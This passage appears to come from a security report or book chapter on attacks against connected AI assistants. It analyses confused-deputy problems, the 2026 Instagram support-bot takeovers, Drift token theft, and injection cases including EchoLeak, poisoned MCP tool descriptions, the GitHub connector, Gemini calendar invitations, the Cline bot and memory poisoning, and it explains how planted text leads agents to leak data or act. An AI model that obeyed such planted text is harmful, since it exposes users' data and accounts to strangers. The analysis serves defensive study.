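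The usual form of token makes this worse. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, typically uses *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who presents them, "without any further proof of identity or intent" (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026). Their scopes specify kinds of operation, such as sending mail, but not the user's task, such as sending this reply to this supplier. *Beyond OAuth* reserves "authorization" for what an agent may do for a particular user on a particular task, and calls the broader boundary access control. In that stricter sense, nobody authorised the stranger's copy of the price list, although the call stayed within the token's scope.

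Some systems log even less than the table shows. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents end up either having the agent reuse the user's own token or giving it a fixed key with overly broad powers. In the first case, the service cannot tell the agent from the user, so the log would make it look as if the employee had sent the price list herself. Newer standards only partly help. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), MCP and Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, standardise endpoint authentication and coarse scopes, but methods for tying authority to individual operations are still research proposals.

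Services can check a person's intent by asking them. A bank does this when it texts a customer before paying a new recipient, though this takes some of the customer's time and attention.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic confused deputy, a compiler, in a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file there.

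The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

*The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on a version of the case, stresses that the operating system checked access and the check succeeded. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but ordinary users did not.

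Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users sometimes had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but someone with legitimate access might want a file there. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and staff would add more. He also pointed out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong, without being changed, when the staff granted the licence. The same thing happens when the employee lets an assistant send her mail after using it only for summaries. The model has not changed, but a stranger's message can now do much more damage.

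According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, but had no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Security researchers call a power like the compiler's licence *ambient authority*. The program always holds it, and the system applies it to whatever the program requests, regardless of whose purpose the request serves. *Confused Deputy*, an online discussion of the case, identifies two essential features: the file's name carried no permission with it, and the system silently used the compiler's own instead. The office assistant's harness does much the same when it attaches the employee's token to every call, regardless of whose words led to the call.

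Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. A compiler that wrote debugging output under the user's authority would then have failed to open the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had powers over things other than files.

Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and grants the power to use it, so whenever a program refers to a file, it also shows its right to use that file. The compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for his debugging output. He could not have supplied one for the billing file, because he had none. Since the power to write the output would have come with the user's request, the compiler would have needed no list of forbidden names.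 Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and reported that some systems that added them to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

For the office assistant, the employee's request to schedule the meeting might come with two capabilities, one to search her mail and one to create a single calendar entry. If an instruction in the supplier's message then led the model to try to send out the price list, the harness would have no capability to attach to that call, so the call would fail.

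This would be a large improvement, but it would help a language model less than it helped the compiler. The compiler's programmers fixed in code which capability went with which output, whereas a model selects the capability each time, based on a context that the attacker has partly written. Planted text could still lead it to put the wrong hour in the calendar entry, because the employee's request came with a capability to write that entry. If she asks the assistant to deal with all her mail, the request has to come with nearly every power that the token gave the assistant before.

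### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In spring 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant, High Touch Support, for help. The tool was meant to let people locked out of their accounts request a password reset link by email. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the system did not properly verify that the address a person supplied matched the one on file for the account. When the addresses differed, it sent the link to the new address instead of rejecting the request.

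The attackers' account is similar. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker connected from near the target's home town, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. The location probably mattered because Meta relied on it as evidence of identity. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) quotes a December 2025 Meta post about how well Meta's systems recognised users' devices and "familiar locations".

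The main events, as far as the sources agree, were these:

- In March 2026, Meta announced the assistant's rollout to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. In a post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it promised that the system could prevent takeovers by noticing access from a new location. Late that month, Telegram users were already discussing the flaw.
- On 17 April the breach began, according to the filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).
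- In the last days of May, attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Others took short usernames, which sell for large sums.
- On 31 May, Meta discovered the flaw and disabled the tool.
- On 5 June, Meta wrote to the attorney general of Nebraska. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users.

The Telegram discussions began about three weeks before the official start of the breach. Either people discussed the method before anyone used it successfully, or the breach began earlier than Meta's date. Sources also disagree about when it ended. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before Meta discovered the problem, according to the company's letter. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*,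 from this week in security, mentions reports that the takeovers were still happening in the first week of June.

The Maine filing gives 20,225 as the total number of people affected. This is more plausibly a maximum than a minimum, though news reports have called it both. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted 37 users in that state who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised party had probably entered. Meta called this an upper bound because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets themselves. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta applies the same caveat to the total. The total averages at most about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May.

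The reports also conflict on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The attackers almost certainly did not get past it. The Decoder's first article claimed that they had bypassed it entirely, but Meta wrote that they could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Meta has an obvious interest in that version, but the hackers who released the video had none, and they also said that their method failed against protected accounts. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to make clear that protected accounts had received password resets but had not been taken over.

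Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the reset links the system had sent. It also forced the affected accounts through a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

The takeovers meet all the conditions for an intrusion through a connected model, though The Decoder reports that Meta denied any intrusion into its own systems. Outsiders wrote what the assistant read, the assistant could act on accounts in ways they could not, and its actions affected Instagram's account system.

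### Prompt injection or a missing check?

The attackers typed their requests directly to the assistant, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and it may not have been prompt injection at all.

The Decoder argues it was, because a language model cannot reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom callers can also talk into handing over an account. This reading would be convincing if Meta had instructed the model to confirm ownership before changing anything and the attackers had got it to skip that check.

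But the published accounts show people asking for a new email address and a password reset, which are requests the assistant existed to handle. An owner who had lost access to her old mailbox might have typed the same words. Nothing in the requests looks like an attempt to replace the developer's instructions, which Meta hasn't published.

Meta blames ordinary code, writing that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". If Meta had put the same faulty code behind a web form with boxes for a username and an email address, anyone could have taken over an account without a language model. If it had kept the assistant but checked the email address against the one on file, the reset would have failed no matter how persuasive the attacker was. A more suspicious model would have refused more often, but the bug would have remained.

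Meta's wording is still rather generous to the assistant. The tool "worked properly" only if the code it called doesn't count as part of the tool, and customers had no reason to make that distinction. The Decoder describes the safeguard as missing from the path that the AI could call, which fits Meta's explanation but puts more of the blame on the decision to give the assistant that path. The developers of the assistant and of the recovery code may each have expected the other's software to verify ownership. That would explain why such a basic check was missing, but Meta has not said whether it happened.

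A strict comparison also turns away the many people who need account recovery because they can no longer read mail at the address on file. They have to prove who they are in some other way, and attackers can try to defeat that too. The Decoder repeats a claim by a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, that attackers fooled Meta's automated identity check with videos generated from victims' public photographs.

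On the public evidence, the missing check explains the takeovers better than prompt injection does. It accounts for them whether or not the model also accepted requests too readily, while the prompt injection explanation depends on facts about the assistant's instructions that nobody outside Meta has.

The idea of a confused deputy survives on either reading. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it with a set $\mathbf{R}$ of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource $s_{target}$ for a user $s_{user}$ and

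$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}.$$

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for all employees' salaries and gets them because the agent is allowed to read the personnel database and the user is not. Both conditions hold in the Instagram case, since the attackers had no right to reset a stranger's password and the assistant had the power to do it. Strictly, the definition also requires an authenticated user, and the attackers had not authenticated as the account owners.

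The formula fails for the office assistant. The user who set the task is the employee, and she has the right to send mail from her own account, so $(s_{user}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$. Whoever wrote the planted text lacks that right but does not appear in the formula. To cover both cases, $s_{user}$ would have to stand for the person whose words caused the call, but that person's identity isn't available to the receiving system.

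That difference limits what other developers can learn from Meta's planned repair. Instagram had the registered address on file, and ordinary code could compare it with the request. The mail service has no similar record to check before sending the price list, because the employee is allowed to send it to anyone and nothing on file shows whether she wanted to.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

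In August 2025, attackers used a chatbot's access to take data from hundreds of companies, without having to deceive a model. The chatbot was Drift, which is owned by the software company Salesloft and which businesses put on their websites. Many of these businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Between March and June 2025, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code. They then entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used these tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes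 of data from Salesforce. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this kind of token theft separately from the confused deputy, of which it says, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." When attackers use a stolen token, the service misidentifies the caller, as Salesforce did when it took the attackers' requests to come from Drift. An injected call does come from the employee's assistant, so the service identifies the caller correctly.

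This makes a stolen token easier to spot in the logs. Salesloft told its customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of network addresses, and that they should treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspicious. That test would not flag the stranger's copy of the price list, because it was sent from the harness's usual server. To protect against theft, Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company whose records the attackers copied, recommends restricting integrations to known addresses and binding credentials to a session, which would make a stolen bearer token much less useful. *AI Identity* describes a newer arrangement in which a vault keeps the credentials and gives the agent only a reference to each one. None of these measures stops a call that the harness itself makes.

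### Broad and long-lived permissions

When an intruder misuses legitimate access through theft or deception, the damage depends on how much that access covers and how long it lasts. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that agents often have broader or longer-lasting permissions than their tasks require. This violates the principle of *least privilege*, that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

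Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. The credential that the attackers stole allowed them to do far more than pass on visitors' messages. Their access lasted from 12 to 17 August, which gave them time to prepare. They listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, studied how the records were related, and then stayed away for almost two days. When they returned, they measured the data and exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

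Shorter-lived tokens would have helped only if the attackers could not renew them. OAuth can supply a *refresh token*, which a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again, and The Hacker News reports that the attackers stole refresh tokens as well. Their access ended only after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Expiry does even less against an injected call, because the harness routinely renews the token itself. The risk depends instead on how long the employee's original approval remains in force. If she connected her mailbox in January for a single project and forgot about it, an attacker can still use the connection in October by planting a message, provided the assistant still reads her mail. A narrow scope helps whether a thief or a deceived assistant presents the token, because a token that can only read mail can't be used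 to send the price list to anybody.

Meta has not described the credential its assistant used, but the assistant's powers were evidently broad and permanent. It could trigger resets for accounts across Instagram, including one named after a former president's White House, and it kept that power between conversations until Meta switched the tool off. Meta could have excluded prominent accounts or capped the number of resets to newly supplied addresses. Either measure would have reduced the number or value of the accounts lost while the check was broken, though neither would have fixed the check itself.

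Permission to read can also give an intruder powers that nobody granted. Larsen and colleagues judged that the Drift attackers mainly wanted credentials, because the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and for access keys to other cloud services. Cloudflare searched its own stolen support cases for credentials and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all. Cloudflare had never asked customers to send credentials, but people paste them into support tickets when something isn't working, and into emails too.

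## How one planted text reaches several connected systems

The Drift attackers had to search the stolen records for credentials themselves. A connected model can do that search for an intruder, because everything it reads enters one context window and any tool call it makes can use any of it.

This is why tools that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together. If the office assistant could only read mail, a stranger's message could make it give the employee a false summary, but it couldn't send anything out. If it could only send what she dictated, no stranger could influence what it sent. Because it can both read and send mail, a stranger's message can make it send him anything in her mailbox.

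### Counting the paths

Suppose the office assistant reads from four sources: mail, shared files, the calendar and its own saved memories. It also has six tools that make changes. One sends mail, three create, move or delete calendar entries, and two save or delete memories. Text from any source can influence a call to any of these tools, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 paths from a source to an action.

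The employee then connects her team's chat service, which the assistant can read and post to. There are now 5 × 7 = 35 paths. Six of the eleven new ones lead from chat messages to the old tools, four lead from the old sources to chat posts, and one leads from chat back to chat. A reviewer who approved the chat connector by itself would have looked at only that last one. In general, with $r$ sources and $a$ acting tools, a connector that both reads and acts adds

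$$(r+1)(a+1) - ra = r + a + 1$$

paths, so each new connector of this kind adds more than the one before.

The count includes some paths that are of little use to an attacker, who can't write directly to the assistant's memory and gains little by deleting a note about meeting times. It also leaves out the choice of which data to steal. If planted text can enter through any of the four sources, collect data from any of them and use any of the six tools, there are up to 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 combinations. Adding the chat service raises the maximum to 5 × 5 × 7 = 175. A product may also have ways for data to leave that nobody thought of as tools.

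### The lethal trifecta

Users need a quicker test than a list of 175 combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers one. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent all of the following:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

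An attacker needs all of these to steal data, so removing any one of them stops the theft. Willison lists 14 earlier reports of such attacks, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. That works when one company controls the whole product. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can close another's channel. The channels are also hard to count, since any tool that can load an image from the web can send data out in the address it requests.

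The test is about theft, but an attacker may want to change something instead. A planted message could make the office assistant delete next week's meetings, accept an invitation or, with a connector to the right system, cancel an order. None of these attacks needs private data or a channel out. The strangers who took over Instagram accounts also wanted Meta's assistant to change something, and would have gained nothing from its other data. Removing the channel out does not prevent such attacks. A later design rule, the Rule of Two, covers the gap by treating a change to another system like communication with the outside.

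### Who was harmed

In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini and assistants with MCP connectors. In 2026, an attacker exploited the same kind of weakness in Cline, a coding tool, and affected its users.

| Case | Where the planted text entered | Powers the assistant held | Boundary crossed | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | An email | Reading an employee's mail and files | Internal data to an outside server | Demonstration, no known victims |
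| Poisoned tool description | The description of an added tool | Reading and sending WhatsApp messages | One connector's text to another connector's tool | Demonstration |
| GitHub connector | A public bug report | Reading private projects and writing to public ones | Private project to public project | Demonstration on test projects |
| Calendar invitations (Gemini) | The title of an invitation | Using the calendar, home devices and phone apps | Calendar to phone and home | Demonstration on the researchers' own accounts |
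| Cline | The title of a bug report | Running commands on a build server | Bug reports to software releases | Unrequested software on real users' computers |

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that data could leak out through the way Copilot displayed its answers. A list of the tools Copilot could use to take actions would have shown no obvious way for data to leave, because Copilot couldn't send email by itself.

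*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft Copilot that began when an outsider emailed an employee. The email was written as though for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The planted text then led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential data written into the image's web address. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server, while she saw what looked like a broken image.

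Microsoft had guarded against some of this by having Copilot remove external links from its answers and letting the chat window load images only from approved domains. But the link filter missed a less common way of writing links, and one of the approved domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. Each component was reasonable on its own, but the attack used the Teams service's normal preview fetching to send data out through an approved domain.

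Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The attack doesn't require the user to click on anything, but she does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. Both records class this as needing no action by the user.

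EchoLeak may have been the first prompt injection exploit to extract data from a production system without a click, as the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper claims. They also call it the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized" to do this at all, but Willison lists earlier cases. If "weaponized" means more than a working demonstration, EchoLeak doesn't qualify either.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address, and visit it. The agent visited the address from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the visit. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and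 there is no public evidence of victims.

### Poisoned tool descriptions and the GitHub connector

An attacker can also plant text in the list of tools that the harness sends with each request. Whoever writes one tool's description can influence how the model uses all the others, because the model reads the whole list.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The researchers connected an assistant to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second MCP server that purportedly supplied a random fact of the day. The second server later changed its tool's description so that the assistant would send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number. MCP's separation of clients didn't prevent this, because both servers' tool descriptions ended up in the same context window.

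An approval prompt that showed the user the recipient's number and the full message would at least have given her a chance to notice the attack. Naming only the WhatsApp tool would not have alerted her, because she had already approved that tool and never had to approve a call to the malicious one. SmarterArticles therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant.

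A month later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that no tool needs to be malicious. In its example, a user with a public project and several private ones on GitHub has connected Claude Desktop to her account. Anyone can file a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, on the public project. When the user asked the assistant to look through the open issues, a planted one led it to read her private projects and publish what it found in a proposed change to the public project. The published text included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and her salary. All of this was test data the researchers had prepared.

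This single connector has the whole trifecta, since it reads strangers' text, reads private data and writes where strangers can read. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to always allow a tool and then stop watching what it does. The company also argues that GitHub can't patch the problem, because each call is legitimate and only the combination does harm.

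Invariant Labs proposes that the harness allow an agent to work with only one project per session. With ten projects, there are 100 possible pairs of a project to read from and a project to write to, and the rule allows only the ten in which both are the same. It also prevents legitimate work across two projects, and it doesn't cover data that leaves through some other connector. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, which is a reason to be careful with its claim that training won't solve the problem. Its evidence for that claim is one demonstration with Claude 4 Opus, without a success rate, and later models resist such attacks much better.

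### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Almost anyone who knows a person's email address can put text into that person's calendar by sending an invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used such invitations to attack Gemini in its web application, its mobile application and Google Assistant.

In Gemini, a main model plans the task and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent returned the title of the invitation, and instructions in that title could then influence what the main model asked the other agents to do. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks that started from invitations, emails or shared documents. These attacks deleted calendar events, extracted emails, turned on a boiler and opened the windows of a flat. Several of them don't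 need a way to send data out, so someone who had checked Gemini only against the trifecta would not have expected them.

On a phone, the attacks also reached software that had no connector to Gemini. Gemini could open web addresses, and opening a Zoom link started the Zoom application, which streamed video of the user. Nassi and colleagues call this lateral movement on the device. A count of paths would include opening an address as one tool, although it leads to every application that an address can start. *The Promptware Kill Chain* adds that in one version the planted text waited until the user typed an ordinary word of thanks. By then the exchange about meetings was over, so the user had little reason to connect it with the attack.

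The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. They scored likelihood by averaging factors such as the equipment, expertise and preparation time an attacker needs, and how much the user has to do, so a threat they call very likely is one that is easy to attempt. None of these factors measures how often Gemini followed the planted text.

The researchers carried out all the attacks on their own accounts and reported them to Google in February 2025. By the time they published, Google had responded by requiring more confirmations before sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and improving its detection of injected text. Google's statement describes the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

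### The Cline release process

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added a bot to their GitHub project to help sort new issues. The bot was Claude with permission to run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The harness put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

The bot's GitHub credential let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish anything. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the weak point was a cache, where automated jobs store files for reuse. The bot shared its cache with the job that published a new version of Cline each night. Anyone who controlled the bot could replace the stored files, wait for the nightly job to run them, and take that job's publishing credentials.

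Security researcher Adnan Khan found this and reported it on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes several further attempts to reach the company, none of which got a useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also replaced its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline took about eight hours to replace that version.

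Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attacker hadn't learned the method from Khan's article, though the dates might suggest it. He recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, twelve days before the article came out. The issue's title contained planted instructions, which its author had apparently copied from a test project that Khan had left public. Bargury is highly confident that the same person later published the altered version. Khan was more cautious about the step in between. He saw signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache around the start of February and thought the bot was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it.

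The attack did minor harm to real users, who installed a coding tool and also got an agent they hadn't asked for. Rizwan calls the added software benign and found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. But the same token could have published malware just as easily. Cline's more popular editor extension was not affected because the company had replaced the extension's credentials correctly.

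Cline has since stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced the long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Cline says any future bot will have read-only access and no shell.

The bot might well have passed a check for the lethal trifecta. It read untrusted text and could reach the internet, but the only secret it held directly was a key for using Claude. The valuable credentials belonged to another job, which didn't use a language model. Counting the bot's tools wouldn't have revealed them either, because the path to them ran through ordinary software that nobody regarded as part of the agent.

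### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

In all these cases, a model acted on text it should have treated as data. Although the model did not misread anything, a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, led to similar results.

The Claude for Chrome extension can work in websites where the user is already logged in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that any other extension able to run scripts on claude.ai could start one of nine built-in tasks, including tasks that read the user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google document. A click on a particular button on the site started a task, and Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click came from a person or a script. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, triggered it with six lines of code.

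Anthropic limited outside requests to the nine tasks to fix an earlier flaw. In April, the security company LayerX had found that another extension could send Claude any prompt. When Claude asked for confirmation, the attacking extension could keep answering yes until Claude went ahead. The limit improved security because attackers could then only choose tasks from the fixed list.

In the default mode, the user still has to approve the forged task before Claude reads anything. If she has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs at once. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second. It demonstrated the trigger, but getting the contents of the mail back to the attacker would take a further step.

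Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped it with three other July attacks as examples of the same flaw. The classification doesn't fit well, because Anthropic wrote the task's instructions and they reached the model through the channel meant for the user's requests. Opus, Sonnet and Fable all behaved the same way, as would a model that ignored every planted instruction. The flaw is better described as a confused deputy, the term LayerX used for its predecessor. The attack still produces an unauthorised call, and it meets the conditions for an intrusion if the forged request makes Claude use access to Gmail that the other extension lacks.

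Training the model would not fix this flaw, but Manifold says that one line of code would reject forged clicks. Anthropic had not released such a fix by 14 July, nearly eight weeks after Manifold reported the problem. It had closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying issue. In late August it took the extension out of beta. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) mentioned built-in defences against prompt injection, but such defences look for hostile text, and this attack uses none. According to Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome* (2026), Google announced a ban on Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants.

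Checking the click would not establish that a request came from the user. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes an attack on Claude Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a browser or phone to an agent on their computer. An extension that controlled the claude.ai page could type requests as the user and click the approval buttons. Claude did not install an unfamiliar package at first, but did so after the attacker sent reassurance in the user's name. The package only opened a calculator, but it did so outside the browser, on a computer that could be different from the one running the extension. Anthropic accepted the report and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October 2026. Weizman's company sells protection against such extensions, but his main point, that being logged in to a website doesn't prove the user asked for a command, still holds.

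### Spread between assistants

An assistant's output often becomes another assistant's input. The office assistant sends mail that a colleague's assistant summarises, and it adds calendar entries that other people's assistants read. If planted text can make the assistant copy it into that output, the text can reach people the attacker never contacted.

Planted text also comes from a more trusted sender once an employee's assistant forwards it to a colleague. Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak reportedly included an option to keep external mail out of Copilot's context in some situations. A rule that checks only the sender's address would let the forwarded message through, because it comes from inside the company.

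The evidence that messages can spread this way comes from experiments. Greshake and colleagues had a mock assistant send planted text to everyone in a simulated address book. Nassi and colleagues cite Morris-II, a worm that researchers built to pass between different AI applications, as the counterpart of their own attacks, which moved between applications on one device. Neither experiment shows how far such a message would spread among real users.

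Whether a message keeps spreading depends on the average number of new assistants that each compromised one compromises in turn. If an assistant writes to $c$ contacts, a share $a$ of them have assistants that read the message and can send mail, and each of those follows the planted text with probability $p$, that number is

$$R = c \times a \times p.$$

Suppose an assistant writes to 200 contacts, a tenth of them have suitable assistants, and $p$ is 3%, about the average success rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Then $R$ is 0.6, and one compromised assistant leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 compromised assistants, including itself. If $p$ were 6%, $R$ would be 1.2 and the message could keep spreading until it ran out of new contacts. Better training could therefore do more against a worm than against a single theft, because it only needs to keep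 $R$ below one, not stop every attempt.

But the average is misleading if many people use the same product, because one text may work on nearly every copy. If a tenth of the contacts used that product, $R$ would be close to 20. A harness that made users approve outgoing mail would also reduce $p$, because the message would have to get past each user as well as each model. Few people would approve 200 identical messages they hadn't written.

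## How planted instructions survive in an assistant's memory

Most attacks on a connected model end with the session, because the harness discards the context and the planted text with it. The attacker then has to get the text in front of the model again. With persistent memory, planted text can lead the assistant to save a note that comes back in later sessions without further effort from the attacker, as Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 with a simple key-value store. *Memory poisoning* means getting content of the attacker's choosing into the assistant's memory. *Persistence* means that the attacker's influence outlasts the session in which it began.

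Suppose a supplier shares a document with the employee, and it contains a planted claim that she wants copies of signed contracts sent to an outside address. When she asks the office assistant to summarise the document, the summary is accurate and nothing leaves the company, but the assistant saves the claim to its memory. Three weeks later she asks it to file a signed contract, and it also sends a copy to that address.

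### Written, retrieved and used

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe such an attack with three functions. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the memory store before the first session, and let the user's input be $U = (q, d)$, where $q$ is her request and $d$ is the document that comes with it. The writing mechanism $W$ then updates the store:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}).$$

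In a later session she makes a new request $U'$. The retrieval mechanism $R$ picks memories from the store, and the model $G$ produces its response from the request and those memories:

$$y = G(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')).$$

For the attack to work, the planted claim has to be among the memories that $W$ writes, then among those that $R$ retrieves, and the response $y$ has to do what the attacker wanted. The chance of success is therefore

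$$P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{written and retrieved}).$$

The document $d$ doesn't appear in the second equation, so a filter that inspects incoming documents during the later session won't find the attacker's text, which arrived weeks earlier.

Products build $W$ differently. In some, including ChatGPT, the model writes to memory itself with a tool call. In others, an *external memory manager*, a separate program with its own language model, reads each exchange afterwards and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. $R$ varies too. Some harnesses load every memory into every session, some have a model choose the relevant ones, and some load the few most similar to the request.

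### Four ways into the store

The supplier's document need not contain anything that looks like a command. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, and only one of them depends on an explicit request:

- Explicit command: text in the context tells the assistant to remember something, and the assistant stores it as told. This is how a user saves a preference deliberately, but a stranger's document can trigger the same write if the model mistakes its text for an instruction.
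- Standing policy: the developer has told the assistant to save anything useful, and the model judges incoming text against that. A false but plausible statement about, say, how staff log in to the company network may qualify on its own merits.
- Summarisation: when a conversation gets too long or a session ends, the harness has the model condense it and stores the result. The summary can carry a stranger's claim along with the user's own remarks.
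- Turning experience into procedure: some agents convert a finished task into a reusable set of steps, often called a skill. If planted text added a step to the task, the skill may include that step.

The last channel is worrying because a skill directs what the agent does, while a stored fact only gives it information. Some agents also revise their skills as they use them. A harmful step that causes no error then looks like a step that works, and later revisions may depend on it.

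### How a claim loses its origin

When the employee asked for the summary, the supplier's document entered the context labelled as a tool result, which gives it less authority than her own words. But the assistant saves a short note that she wants copies of contracts sent to a certain address, without the label or any mention that the supplier's document was the only source.

Dash and colleagues attribute the loss to both the model and the software around it. A model that reads text from many sources in one context window can't reliably tell afterwards which source a statement came from. Typical systems also save whatever the model selects for storage, without checking it first.

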